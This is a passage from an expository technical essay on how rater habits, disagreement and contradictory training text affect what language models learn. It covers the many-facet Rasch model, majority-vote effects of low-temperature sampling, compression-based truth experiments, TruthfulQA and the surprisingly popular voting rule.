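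In practice, nobody has a list of the features a person uses or a record of what that person believed about each one. Lang and Forré show that a developer does not need an exact list if they have a richer set of features from which the person's own can be built. They suggest looking for that set inside a large pretrained model. This would use the model's internal representations differently from a representation reward, because the raters would still supply the values and the developer would use the model only to work out what the raters thought they were seeing. The work is theoretical, and the developer would still need to know which mistaken beliefs the raters hold.

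### Habits of individual raters

Raters also differ from one another in regular ways, which researchers who study educational tests call rater effects. *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) applies methods from educational testing to ratings of AI outputs. A severe rater gives lower scores than colleagues do for the same work. A rater with central tendency avoids the ends of the scale. A halo effect occurs when a general impression of an answer affects separate judgments about it.

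Hosking and colleagues found something like a halo effect when they paired some outputs with the wrong prompts. The mismatch made these outputs irrelevant but didn't change whether their facts were true, and the instructions asked crowdworkers to judge factual accuracy regardless of the prompt. The crowdworkers still reported more factual errors in the mismatched outputs.

Developers need overlapping ratings to separate these habits from random slips. Suppose Ana gives answer 1 a score of 6 and answer 2 a score of 4, while Ben gives them 4 and 2. Both think answer 1 is two points better, and Ben is two points harsher. If Ben had scored only answer 1 and Ana only answer 2, both answers would have received a 4 and looked equally good. When several raters score the same answers, which statisticians call a crossed design, developers can see how the raters differ. When one rater scores the same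 answer twice, developers can see random error. If Ana gives an answer a 6 in March and a 4 in April, neither the answer's quality nor her usual severity can explain the change.

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish use a standard model, the many-facet Rasch model, to estimate all of this at once. For output $n$, criterion $i$, rater $j$ and score $k$, it is

$$\log\frac{P_{nijk}}{P_{nij(k-1)}} = \theta_n - \delta_i - \rho_j - \tau_{jk}$$

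The left side is the log-odds of a score of $k$ rather than $k-1$. On the right, $\theta_n$ is the output's quality, $\delta_i$ is how hard it is to score well on the criterion, $\rho_j$ is the rater's severity, and $\tau_{jk}$ describes how that rater uses each step of the scale.

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish fitted the model to 6,312 ratings that 15 trained raters gave to news summaries in an OpenAI study. In the raw averages, the highest-ranked language model was T5, which was trained to imitate human-written summaries. After the correction, two models trained on human feedback ranked above both T5 and the human-written summaries. One of those two had unusually severe raters, including one who rarely gave scores away from the middle of the scale. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish call the result a proof of concept, and many summaries had ratings from only one person. But it shows that raters'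 individual habits can change which system looks best when different people rate different outputs.

The model can't detect a habit that all raters share. If every rater's severity and every answer's quality rise by one, $\theta_n - \rho_j$ is unchanged and so are all the predicted ratings. The data therefore show only how severe raters are compared with one another. A shared error tied to particular answers is even harder to find. If every rater gives an answer an extra point for confident wording, the model counts that point as part of the answer's quality.

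Severity does little harm in RLHF, because a rater who takes two points off everything takes them off both answers in a comparison, and the preference stays the same. A halo effect can change the preference, because one answer may make a better general impression than the other. Both errors are regular and easy to describe, like those in Yudkowsky's item 20, but only the halo effect would train a reward model to score the wrong answer higher.

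### Agreement is not accuracy

Developers often judge the quality of their ratings by how well raters agree, since agreement is cheap to measure and correct answers may be unavailable. But agreement can't distinguish a good panel from a consistently mistaken one. Suppose two raters judge yes-or-no questions independently, and each is right with probability $p$. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

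$$P(\text{agree}) = p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

If two raters choose between two labels, and each is independently correct with probability $p$, they agree 82% of the time whether $p$ is 0.9 or 0.1. Agreement is even less informative about accuracy when their errors are correlated, because each shared mistake counts as agreement.

Corrections for chance don't solve this. Abdulmumin and colleagues used a version of kappa, a common measure of agreement, which can be written as

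$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - 1/k}{1 - 1/k}$$

where $P_o$ is the share of pairs of labels that match and $k$ is the number of possible labels. With their five labels, the fall from 0.92 to 0.60 means that matching pairs fell from about 94% to 68%. The correct label appears nowhere in the formula. If everyone gave every tweet the same wrong label, $\kappa$ would be 1.

In their data, agreement was 0.98 when all three people labelled a tweet within the same minute and 0.65 when they labelled it more than a day apart. Much of the simultaneous work probably came early, when they were fresh, which could explain some of the difference. The tool did not show them one another's labels, but they may have been sitting together and talking. If so, part of the 0.98 would reflect a loss of independence.

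Training raters to agree can make their labels less useful. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, describe how researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles, developed a scheme for classifying violence on television. The researchers focused on getting coders to agree, and succeeded. The scheme put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as *Walker, Texas Ranger*, a crime drama full of fights. The coders applied the rules consistently, but the rules did not match what viewers mean by violence.

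The layout of a labeling task can also shift all raters' labels together. *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023) collected new labels for the same 3,000 tweets under five layouts. Some raters chose between "hate speech", "offensive language" and "neither" on one screen, while others answered separate questions in different orders. The layout affected both the labels and the models trained on them. Checking agreement among raters who used the same layout would not reveal this effect.

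### Differences of opinion

Some disagreement between raters is not error. Kraus and Kroll distinguish tasks by how much they depend on the rater's own beliefs. A count of how often a name appears in a document has one right answer, so a rater who gives a different one has miscounted. Whether a remark is sexist depends partly on people's experiences and values, and careful raters can disagree about it indefinitely.

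*The Origin and Value of Disagreement Among Data Labelers* (2021) describes a study in which people with more anti-Black prejudice were less likely to regard hate speech against Black people as a hate crime and more likely to defend it as free speech. Two raters who differ in this prejudice may understand a remark equally well and still label it differently. The average of their panel's labels reflects the mix of opinions in the panel, so it would change with different members.

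The same set of ratings can contain both kinds of disagreement. In the Setswana tweets, annotators most often disagreed about whether a tweet was negative or neutral, partly because political comments often use irony or indirect phrasing that supports either reading. This disagreement became more common in the later batches, when two of the annotators were giving longer runs of identical labels. Abdulmumin and colleagues could distinguish the two patterns only because their software recorded when each person applied each label.

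## How training on contradictory text treats scattered and consistent errors

Unlike a team of raters, the people whose writing is used for training work under many different conditions and often contradict one another. One writer says a painkiller is safe to take every four hours, and another says every six. A developer who takes a reward from a pretrained model's concepts hopes that those concepts reflect what the more accurate writers said. The pretraining objective doesn't require this, because a model that met it perfectly would produce each wrong answer as often as the writers did.

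### Copying the mixture

Suppose that 70% of the writers who mention a certain drug give the right interval between doses, and the other 30% all give the same wrong one. Let $p$ be the probability that the model assigns to the right interval. The penalty in pretraining is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to whatever the writer actually wrote, so the average penalty on this question is

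$$L(p) = -0.7\ln p - 0.3\ln(1-p)$$

The penalty is lowest at $p = 0.7$, where it equals 0.61. A model that was 90% sure of the right answer would have an average penalty of 0.76, because it would be penalized heavily on the 30% of passages that give the wrong one. More training on the same text would push it back toward 70%. So pretraining works against averaging the error away, which would require the model to settle firmly on the majority answer.

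*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) makes a more general version of this argument. If scaling a model's higher probabilities up or down would improve its predictions, further training can still make that improvement. A well-trained base model, one that has only been through pretraining, should therefore be roughly calibrated, and a calibrated model makes some errors. This is consistent with OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4, which found that the pretrained model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions. Later reinforcement learning can make a model less calibrated.

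Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, turned the same property into a limit on imitation. Let $k$ people answer questions, and let $f_i(y|x)$ be the probability that person $i$ gives answer $y$ to question $x$. A randomly chosen person answers each question. With unlimited data, the best predictor of the answers is the average of the $k$ people:

$$\hat f(y|x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} f_i(y|x)$$

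Now give every answer a score, and let $R(f)$ be the expected score of someone who answers according to $f$. The expected score of an average of distributions is the average of their expected scores, so

$$R(\hat f) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} R(f_i) \le \max_i R(f_i)$$

This is the paper's Proposition 1. If three people are right 90%, 60% and 30% of the time, a model that imitates all three perfectly is right 60% of the time, the average of the three.

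The proof assumes that each person is equally likely to answer any question. If people write mostly about subjects they know, the mixture can be better than any one of them. This advantage matters most for mistakes that non-experts share.

### Turning the mixture into a vote

A model's probabilities don't fully determine what it writes. Whoever runs the model also chooses a temperature $\tau$, which usually changes the probability of each continuation from $p(y)$ to

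$$p_\tau(y) = \frac{p(y)^{1/\tau}}{\sum_{y'} p(y')^{1/\tau}}$$

At a temperature of 1, the model samples from the mixture it learned. Low-temperature sampling favours whatever was already most probable. If the right answer has a probability of 40% and two wrong answers have 30% each, the model gives the right answer about 90% of the time at a temperature of 0.1. As the temperature approaches zero, the model always gives the most probable answer, as in a vote where the most common answer wins.

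Zhang and colleagues prove that a model can beat its best source at all sufficiently low temperatures if and only if always choosing the most probable answer would beat that source. In the simplest case, the only source is a teacher who knows every answer but picks one of ten options at random on 30% of questions. The teacher gives the right answer 73% of the time and each wrong one 3% of the time. A student who learns these frequencies exactly and then always gives the most frequent answer is right every time.

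They tested this on chess. From about a billion games played on the website Lichess, they kept only games by players rated below a cap of 1000, 1300 or 1500, and trained a separate network on each set. Each network had 50 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and received games as strings of moves, without a picture of the board or a statement of the rules. To rate the networks, they had each one play 300 games against Stockfish, a standard chess program, at three levels of difficulty.

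At a temperature of 0.001, the networks capped at 1000 and 1300 both played at around 1500, well above any player whose games they had learned from. They did so only at low temperatures, as the theory predicts.

Most of the gain came from a small number of positions. Over 100 games by the network capped at 1000, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the estimated chance of winning by about 2 percentage points on average, and by more than 5 points in some positions. Weak players often play sensibly until they blunder at a critical moment. If they blunder in different ways, the sensible move is still the most common one in the games, and a network that always picks it avoids the blunder.

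The network capped at 1500 did not surpass its sources. Zhang and colleagues think this is because its data were less diverse. They found that in positions that came up more than 100 times in a sample of games, players' moves varied most in the games capped at 1000 and least in those capped at 1500. A player rated 1000 may play much like a 1500-rated player who also makes random blunders. But random blunders apparently don't fully explain the difference between players rated 1500 and 2000, and a 1500-rated player may lack ideas that others at that level also lack.

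This explanation is plausible, but the measurement only partly supports it. Better players' moves would vary less just because more of them find the good move, so lower variety doesn't show that their remaining mistakes are shared. Positions common enough to measure come mostly from openings and endgames, but many decisive errors probably happen in the middlegame. Both successful networks reached about 1500, which may be close to the limit for a network of this size that isn't given the board position. Training a larger network on the same 1500-capped games would help to separate the two explanations.

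Lower temperatures also improved several language models' answers to reading-comprehension questions. That is a less direct test because nobody capped the skill of the people who wrote those models' training text.

### When wrong answers converge

Researchers have little control over which mistakes chess players share. To control this exactly, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, invented a world of about 25,000 entities linked by 54,500 facts, with fictional names so that no model could have seen the facts before. Each simulated expert knew a fixed share of the facts. For every other fact, the expert held a false belief, made by swapping in a random entity of the same type, such as another country. The experts then wrote paragraphs stating their true and false beliefs about the entities, and the researchers trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019,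 on 10 million of these paragraphs.

With 100 experts who each knew only 20% of the facts, the model completed more than 80% of the facts correctly when it always chose the most probable answer. At a temperature of 1, its accuracy stayed close to 20%, the level of a single expert, as Proposition 1 implies. As in List and Goodin's cases, the correct answer wins with a minority of the votes because about 20 of the 100 experts agree on it, while the other 80 are scattered across many false answers.

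Removing errors by majority vote depends on the experts' errors being independent. Abreu and colleagues note that non-experts often share misconceptions, so a majority vote can't be relied on to remove them.

A little agreement among the wrong answers can reverse the result. If 24 of the 80 people who don't know the fact give the same wrong answer, and the other 56 still make 56 different mistakes, the popular wrong answer leads the 20 experts' right one by 24 votes to 20. At a temperature of 1, a model that had learned this mixture would still give the right answer 20% of the time. At 0.1, the popular answer is $(24/20)^{10}$, or about 6.2, times as likely as the right one, so the model is right only about 14% of the time. As the temperature approaches zero, the model's chance of being right also approaches zero.

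Only 20 experts give the correct answer, so the popular error becomes the most common answer if slightly more than a quarter of the mistaken experts share it. Low-temperature sampling is therefore good at removing idiosyncratic errors, but it makes the model repeat the leading shared error more consistently. The setting that raised the model's accuracy from 20% to over 80% would lower it from 20% to near zero on facts like this one.

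### Whether training itself favours the truth

Lowering the temperature doesn't directly help a representation reward, because a probe reads the network's internal state before an answer is sampled. It would help more if training itself gave correct answers extra weight. The ideal learner in Proposition 1 doesn't do this, but it can fit each question separately. A real network uses the same parameters for every question, so it learns answers that follow a general pattern more easily than answers it has to memorise.

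Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested whether training on contradictory text favours the truth. A good predictor of text can also compress it, so training can be seen as a search for a short description of the text, made up of rules and whatever those rules leave unexplained. Correct algebra needs only a few rules, whereas random slips follow no rule, so each one makes the description longer. But a mistake made the same way every time also follows a rule, which may be as short as the correct one. On this account, training favours consistency, and helps the truth only when errors are inconsistent.

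The main experiments used 5,000 problems in arithmetic, factoring, equation solving and differentiation. Each problem appeared once with a correct worked solution and once with a wrong one. In one set of texts the wrong solutions contained random errors, and in another they followed the same false rule for each type of problem. A false rule might drop a term from every derivative. Krestnikov generated and checked the mathematics by computer and trained networks of 3.5 million to 86 million parameters from scratch on these texts.

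The latest version of the paper measures the share of probability that goes to the correct solution:

$$\text{share} = \frac{P(\text{correct})}{P(\text{correct}) + \sum_j P(\text{wrong}_j)}$$

The sum covers every wrong solution the error-generating procedure could have produced for that problem. Each problem appears once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one, so a network that only copies the mixture gives the correct solution a share of exactly 50%. A higher share shows a preference for the correct solution that the frequencies don't explain.

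With random errors, the 86-million-parameter networks put 59.0% of the probability on correct solutions, so training removed some of the scattered error but left about 41% of the probability on wrong solutions. With a consistent false rule, the networks showed no preference for correct solutions. The correct share was between 46.7% and 49.3% on problems where the correct and false solutions were equally long, and between 49.3% and 49.9% in a variant where each problem appeared with only one of the two solutions. A separate series that varied the description length of the false rules had one exception, so consistency does not always produce an even split.

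The difference also appeared when the networks generated solutions by choosing the most probable symbol at each step. The 86-million-parameter networks factored 70.4% of expressions correctly after training with random errors and 38.3% after training with the consistent rule. This agrees with the voting results, since a consistent rule puts all the wrong votes on one solution.

### Why pairwise accuracy misled

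Earlier versions of the paper made much stronger claims based on a different measure, pair accuracy, which is how often the network assigned a higher probability to the correct solution than to a single wrong one. For the 86-million-parameter networks, this was about 87% of the time when the errors were random and about half the time when they were consistent. Training therefore appeared to strongly favor the truth unless the errors were consistent.

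Suppose a network copies the mixture perfectly and gives 50% of its probability to the correct solution. If the errors are random, the other 50% may be spread over ten wrong solutions, with 5% each. The correct solution then beats each wrong one by 50 to 5, and pair accuracy is 100%, even though the network is only reproducing the frequencies in its training text. If the errors are consistent, the single wrong solution also gets 50%, so pair accuracy is about chance. Copying alone could therefore produce most of the contrast between random and consistent errors.

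Krestnikov now estimates that pair accuracy overstates the preference above chance by a factor of three to four. At 86 million parameters, pair accuracy is 87.4%, about 37 points above chance, while the share is 9 points above chance.

The latest version withdraws claims from the first version that did not survive these controls. In one of the most striking earlier results, pair accuracy rose from 47% with a single false rule to 78% with two, chosen at random for each problem, and 88% with ten. Adding a second rule splits the false half of the probability into two quarters, so the correct solution has 50% against 25% for each false one, even without any preference from training. The result therefore does not establish that a second false rule is enough to make falsehood hard to compress, as it had seemed to. Krestnikov now treats this experiment and the series on description length as negative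 controls, and no longer as evidence for the compression mechanism.

Two other claims have narrowed. The earlier versions reported that the preference for truth grew steadily with network size. The latest version reports the preference as established at 86 million parameters, on two sets of texts, but not in smaller networks. The earlier versions also reported that networks still preferred correct solutions when random errors outnumbered them nine to one, but that result also relied on pair accuracy, so splitting could explain it.

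The new measure has the opposite weakness. A network that hasn't learned the material well gives a little probability to every possible wrong answer, and the formula adds all of it up. This happened with Krestnikov's Wikipedia paragraphs, where another name of the same type replaced the correct one and there were 2,764 possible wrong answers on average. Even networks trained on unaltered Wikipedia had shares between 1.7% and 5.6%, when they should have been close to 100%, so the measure was uninformative about random errors there. It may also have hidden a preference in the smaller mathematical networks, so the lack of an established effect below 86 million parameters is not good evidence that none exists.

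### Learning which false rule applies

The share adds the two false rules together, which removes the split between them, so it can test the compression idea more fairly. When there are several false rules and chance decides which one applies to a problem, the network can never predict the choice, but if the choice follows a learnable pattern, the false solutions form a single predictable system.

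Krestnikov ran this test on networks of up to 3.08 billion parameters. Making the choice learnable shifted the share toward the false solutions, as the compression account predicts. This is better evidence for that account than the jump from one rule to two, because splitting the votes alone can't produce such a shift.

The evidence is still not conclusive. The texts for the two conditions were not otherwise matched. Some shares were below 50%, and the cause is unresolved. Neither copying the mixture nor an even contest between two equally simple systems would produce such shares. Training also covered less than half of the training text for the networks between 1.12 and 3.08 billion parameters. Krestnikov reports the shift as a measurement and compression as one interpretation of it. An earlier attempt to link the two more directly used a standard compression program on the test texts from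 nine conditions. Better compression of the false solutions was only weakly associated with lower pair accuracy, and the association was not statistically significant.

### How often each answer appears

Most real disagreements aren't evenly balanced, so Krestnikov also varied the number of random wrong solutions for each correct one. The table gives results for networks with 86 million parameters.

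| Wrong solutions per correct one | Share if the network copied the mixture | Measured share | Pair accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 56.3% | 88.7% |
| 2 | 33.3% | 44.9% | 79.4% |
| 4 | 20.0% | 36.1% | 76.3% |

The first share is lower than 59.0% because this comparison includes problems where the wrong solution to one problem can be the same as a solution to another. Each row is based on only two training runs. When correct and wrong solutions had equal lengths, the networks exceeded the copied share by 7 to 11 points, somewhat less than in the table.

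The networks gave scattered errors less weight than their frequency implied, and this correction did not weaken as the errors became more common. But in the last row, wrong solutions still had almost two-thirds of the probability. Low-temperature sampling could remove much of this remaining error, since it was split among an average of about eight wrong solutions per problem.

When the errors were consistent, by contrast, the smallest networks followed the majority. With 40% of the solutions correct and 60% following the false rule, they assigned the correct solution a higher probability on only 27.8% of problems. With 20% correct, this fell to 9.6%. Pair accuracy is a fair measure here because each problem has only one false solution, so probability isn't divided among several wrong answers. With four false solutions for every correct one, sampling at a low temperature would have produced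 a wrong answer on most problems.

Rolnick and colleagues found a similar contrast in digit recognition, but the evidence from text is more limited. It comes from one author, using small networks and mostly synthetic mathematics, where a few rules determine the correct answer. Ordinary facts are less regular. Nobody can derive the safe dose of one drug from the safe doses of others, so the truth may have less of an advantage in simplicity. In an invented world described in sentences, with 50 entities and 15 rules, random errors gave a pair accuracy of only 57.7%, some of which could be due to vote splitting. A test with one billion parameters, trained mainly on web text with 8% contradictory mathematics mixed in, found 77% with random errors and 47% with consistent ones. Vote splitting could have affected this test too, and Krestnikov trained only one network for each condition.

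### Text that contains checks

A consistent error can become harder for a model to learn when the text also records something that depends on the correct answer. Krestnikov tested this by adding a check to each solution, such as substituting the result back into the equation. A correct solution left no remainder, while a solution by the false rule left one that depended on the particular numbers and was hard to predict.

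Adding checks raised the smallest networks' pair accuracy from 47.2% to 70.9%, although the false rule was as consistent as before. When Krestnikov removed the checks from the same tasks, accuracy was 44.3%. The effect was smaller in larger networks, with accuracy of 60.5% at 86 million parameters. Krestnikov warns against reading a trend into this, because pair accuracy and the share converge as networks grow, and this experiment used only pair accuracy.

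The results depended on the kind of check. Undoing a chain of arithmetic steps exposed the false rule on 96% of problems, but the networks still preferred the false solution when the check was an approximate one on the slope of a tangent. In another experiment, the false rule was that $a \times b$ equals $a \times (b-1)$, and the text sometimes gave an actual count of objects that contradicted the prediction. The counts had almost no effect. The prediction was always too low by exactly $a$, so the networks could learn the discrepancy as one more rule.

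Text about medicine has checks of this kind too. A false belief that two drugs are safe together should sometimes conflict with hospital reports about patients who took both. Experiments on algebra can't settle the empirical question of whether enough of these conflicts appear in the training text in a form that no simple excuse can explain away.

Training on accurate text may correct a false claim without correcting everything the model learned from it. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) compared models trained on false documents with models trained on matched truthful ones. They tested factual questions and decisions that depended on the facts, including choices in a game about capital cities. Some models answered the factual question correctly but still leaned toward the false answer in their decisions. Training on truthful corrections restored correct factual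 answers but not the decisions that depended on them, so a developer who checked only direct answers would have missed the remaining error.

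## Mistakes that most or all writers share

If most writers make the same mistake, training on more text or sampling at a lower temperature won't remove it. Whether a model can still arrive at the truth depends on what else people wrote. An informed minority may have pointed out the mistake. If nobody did, writers may still have recorded measurements that contradict the common view, or the premises of a proof that it is wrong. For some mistakes, the text contains no such evidence.

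### When informed writers contradict the majority

Many people believe that cracking your knuckles leads to arthritis, although medical writers mostly say that it doesn't. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) built *TruthfulQA*, a test of 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of misconceptions like this. The questions cover 38 categories, such as health, law and superstition. They tried a first batch on GPT-3, OpenAI's largest model at the time, and dropped the questions it consistently got right, which left 437. They then wrote the other 380 using what they had learned about its weaknesses. An answer counted as truthful if it asserted nothing false about the real world, so "no comment" was truthful but a claim that holds only within astrology was not.

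The most truthful model, GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthfulness, gave truthful answers to 58% of the questions. One person with internet access and a suggested two minutes per question gave truthful answers to 94%. The prompt seems to have worked mainly by making GPT-3 less committal, since only 21% of its answers were both truthful and informative, compared with 87% of the person's. Lin and colleagues chose many of the questions because GPT-3 had failed on them, which somewhat inflates the gap. Still, a hurried rater with a search engine would have been much more reliable on these questions than a model that imitated the web.

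Larger models generally did worse. When Lin and colleagues asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest version of GPT-3 explained what a mirror is, and the largest predicted seven years of bad luck. We would expect this if the errors came from the training text, because a model that predicts text better also reproduces popular falsehoods more faithfully. The larger models might instead have done worse because the questions were oddly worded. The researchers tested this by changing one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia. Larger models did better on those versions, so wording is unlikely to explain most of the errors.

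Feedback from raters later removed many of these mistakes. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) states that GPT-4 was only slightly better than GPT-3.5 on TruthfulQA after pretraining, but improved a great deal after RLHF. Raters can't have taught it the truth about every superstition individually. More likely, GPT-4 had already learned what informed writers say about these subjects, and feedback made it give their answers more often. A representation reward would also rely on what the model had already learned from informed writers.

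Current chatbots correctly answer questions about cracking knuckles and breaking mirrors, but their scores on TruthfulQA are hard to interpret. *BenchMarker* (2026), an audit of multiple-choice tests, found 47% of its sampled TruthfulQA questions online, so a model may have seen the answers in training. In 2025 Lin and colleagues released a version with one correct and one incorrect answer per question, to stop models from finding the right answer by eliminating similar-looking ones. *Judging by the Cover* (2026) showed that a simple classifier could exploit this version too, using six surface features of the answers, mainly whether they contained a negation. Correct answers to questions about myths often deny something. A high score today could therefore come from memorized answers or surface cues, so the test is better evidence about the models of 2021 than about current ones.

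### People who write about what they know

The knuckle example suggests one way a model could learn a view that only a minority holds. Most people who hold the false belief rarely write about joints, whereas rheumatologists write about them often. Abreu and colleagues use the term "skill selection" for a model learning each subject mainly from the people who know it.

They state the condition for two writers, $a$ and $b$. Let $r_x(f_a)$ be writer $a$'s expected score on question $x$, and let $g(a|x)$ be the probability that a passage on that question comes from writer $a$. A model that imitates the combined text can outperform both writers only if

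$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[(r_x(f_a) - r_x(f_b))\,(g(a|x) - g(b|x))\big] > 0$$

For an imitator to be right more often than the writers it imitates, the writer who is better on a question must, on average, also write more about it. Suppose a pharmacist is right about medicines 90% of the time and about law 30% of the time, and a lawyer is the reverse. Each is right 60% of the time across the two subjects. If each writes 80% of the text on their own subject, a perfect imitator of their combined text is right $0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.3 = 78\%$ of the time. If they write equally about both subjects, the imitator is right only 60% of the time, the same as each writer.

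The condition is necessary but not sufficient. If the pharmacist knew more and wrote more about both subjects, the condition would hold, but a model that imitated both writers would still do worse than the pharmacist alone.

Unlike a majority vote, skill selection doesn't depend on a low temperature. The pharmacist's answers already dominate the model's learned probabilities, so a probe that reads the model's internal state could also benefit.

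Abreu and colleagues tested the idea in their invented world of fictional entities. They divided its facts into 5,000 clusters and gave each simulated expert a different level of knowledge, $s$, of each cluster. Overall, each expert knew either 1% or 10% of the facts. An expert wrote down a fact with probability

$$p = \alpha s + (1 - \alpha)$$

At $\alpha = 0$, experts write about all subjects equally, and at $\alpha = 1$, they write about a subject only to the extent that they know it. The trained model's accuracy rose consistently as $\alpha$ increased from 0.8 to 1, and became nearly perfect with enough experts.

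An $\alpha$ of 0.8 is a weaker requirement than it sounds. If an expert knew 1% of the facts perfectly and was wrong about everything else, only about 5% of their written statements would be correct at $\alpha = 0.8$. Even at 0.99, half would be wrong. When a writer knows only a small share of the facts, even occasional statements outside their expertise can outnumber the correct ones.

The model could handle this because the experts' false beliefs were still random substitutions, which rarely coincide. Abreu and colleagues present skill selection as the remedy for misconceptions that non-experts share, but in the experiment as they describe it, the non-experts didn't share one. If they had, the informed writers would have needed to produce more text on the subject than everyone who repeated the popular error. Informed writers may do so on drug interactions, which few laypeople discuss, but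 are less likely to on diets or crime, where people with strong opinions and little knowledge write a great deal.

### Answers that are more popular than expected

Informed people can also be identified by their knowledge that most others are wrong. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) bases a voting rule on this. Each person answers the question and predicts how others will answer. The rule then selects the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that gets more votes than people predicted.

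Their main example is the question "Is Philadelphia the capital of Pennsylvania?" Most people say yes, because it is a large and famous city, but the capital is Harrisburg. Suppose 60% of people would say yes if Philadelphia weren't the capital, and 90% would if it were. Everyone knows these two figures but not which situation is real, and considers the two situations equally likely before thinking about the question.

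By Bayes' rule, someone who leans toward yes believes with probability $0.9/(0.9+0.6) = 0.6$ that Philadelphia is the capital, and so predicts a yes vote of $0.6 \times 90\% + 0.4 \times 60\% = 78\%$. Someone who leans toward no believes it with probability $0.1/(0.1+0.4) = 0.2$ and predicts 66%. Since Philadelphia isn't the capital, 60% vote yes, and the average prediction is $0.6 \times 78\% + 0.4 \times 66\% = 73.2\%$. The yes vote is below the average prediction, so the rule picks no, even though most people voted yes.

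The rule works because each prediction averages the votes a person would expect if the answer were true and if it were false. As long as an answer is more popular when it is true than when it is false, people will underestimate how many votes the true answer gets. Prelec and colleagues showed that asking people how confident they are can't replace the predictions, by constructing two questions with identical votes and confidence but opposite correct answers.

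Across 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and the prices of artworks, the rule made 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting. It made 48% fewer errors on the capitals but only 14% fewer on general knowledge. A panel can do worse than its own members, as happened with expensive art. An average art professional had a 30% chance of placing a $100,000 work above $30,000, but a majority of the professionals did so only 10% of the time. They all knew that expensive works are rare, and majority voting counts that shared knowledge once for every voter. The rule in effect lowered the share of votes needed for a high price from half to about a quarter.

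Writers sometimes predict other people's views while stating their own. Someone who writes "contrary to popular belief" gives an answer and predicts that most people would give a different one. People who hold the popular belief have no reason to write this. A model could in principle learn that claims introduced this way tend to be accurate, although conspiracy theorists also use the phrase.

### Testing the rule on language models

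Goel (2023), in *On the Truthfulness of 'Surprisingly Likely' Responses of Large Language Models*, adapted the idea to a single pretrained model. In place of people's predictions, Goel used the probability of an answer when the model sees only a question mark, and scored each answer $r$ to a question $q$ by

$$\tau(r,q) = \frac{P(r \mid q)}{P(r \mid \text{"?"})}$$

An answer such as "Amsterdam" is probable after many questions about Dutch cities, which lowers its score, while "The Hague" scores higher because it is probable mainly when the question calls for it. On TruthfulQA, choosing the answer with the highest ratio instead of the most probable one raised the accuracy of LLaMA-2 70B from 37% to 58%, compared with about 46% for guessing. Accuracy improved in most categories, but the 7-billion-parameter model fell from 75% to 8% on questions about misinformation. The correct answer to many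 of these questions is "I have no comment."

Flaws in TruthfulQA may account for part of the gain. Goel noticed that accuracy seemed to rise further with a variant that gave even more weight to how improbable an answer is in general and barely used the question. That variant is probably using differences in how the true and false answers are worded. On two tests of everyday reasoning, though, the ratio helped or made little difference, so it doesn't merely reverse the model's first choice.

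Panels of models have done worse with the original rule. In *Consensus is Not Verification*, Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) asked five models to answer four sets of yes-or-no questions and predict how other models would answer. With 25 answers from each model, neither the surprisingly popular rule nor four other ways of combining answers consistently beat a single answer. The models predicted one another's answers better than they predicted which answers were correct.

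On 35 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level problems, reversing the rule's choice gave the right answer 80% of the time. The exam's compilers kept questions that leading models had failed, so a panel of models was bound to do badly, and 35 questions is a small sample. But the rule also failed to help on ordinary factual questions. In a separate test, reported in *Bayesian Truth Serum for LLMs?*, Liu had four models judge 871 code review items. The rule was about one percentage point less accurate than a majority vote, but its estimates of its own reliability were better.

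Denisov-Blanch and colleagues blame the lack of an expert minority. The surprisingly popular rule needs some respondents who know the answer and foresee the majority's error, and models rarely divide in that way. *Beyond Majority Voting* (Ai, Pan and colleagues, 2025) gives a nearly opposite reason, arguing that the majority of a panel of strong models is usually right, so a rule designed to overturn majorities can add little. The paper proves that, on average, the correct answer's lead is at least as large under ordinary voting as under the surprisingly popular rule. Its main proof assumes that the models' errors are independent once the correct answer is fixed, which rules out shared misconceptions. The explanations can both be right, the first for hard questions and the second for easy ones. Either way, having a minority of human writers who know better doesn't produce a minority of models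 that answer correctly, because each model has learned from the whole mixture of writers.

### When everyone is wrong but the evidence is in the text

In 1911 physicists used Newton's theory of gravity, and no book contained a correct replacement. But astronomers had known for half a century that Mercury's orbit turns slightly faster than Newton's theory predicts, by about 43 arcseconds per century in later measurements. Some had proposed an unseen planet near the sun to explain the difference. Einstein had published special relativity in 1905, and in 1907 he proposed that gravity and acceleration have the same local effects. His general theory of relativity, completed in 1915, accounted for Mercury's orbit without an extra planet.

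According to *The Free Press Journal*'s *'It's Soon'* (2026), Google DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis has proposed testing for artificial general intelligence by training a system only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it could derive general relativity. Neither averaging the views of the physicists of 1911 nor selecting the best of them would produce the theory. To pass, a system would have to notice that the recorded facts fit together badly and find a theory that reconciles them.

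Researchers at the University of Zurich have trained a set of models, called Ranke-4B, on text from before set dates, the earliest being 1913. The models have four billion parameters and are meant for studying how people of the time wrote and thought. Their developers warn that they reproduce the racism and misogyny of their sources. This is expected of models trained to predict such text, and is little evidence of whether a much stronger system could reason its way out of the period's mistakes. A small model could fail to do so even if the text contained enough evidence. Success could also mislead, because old collections can include reprints with modern footnotes, and researchers who know the answer can give it away in their prompts.

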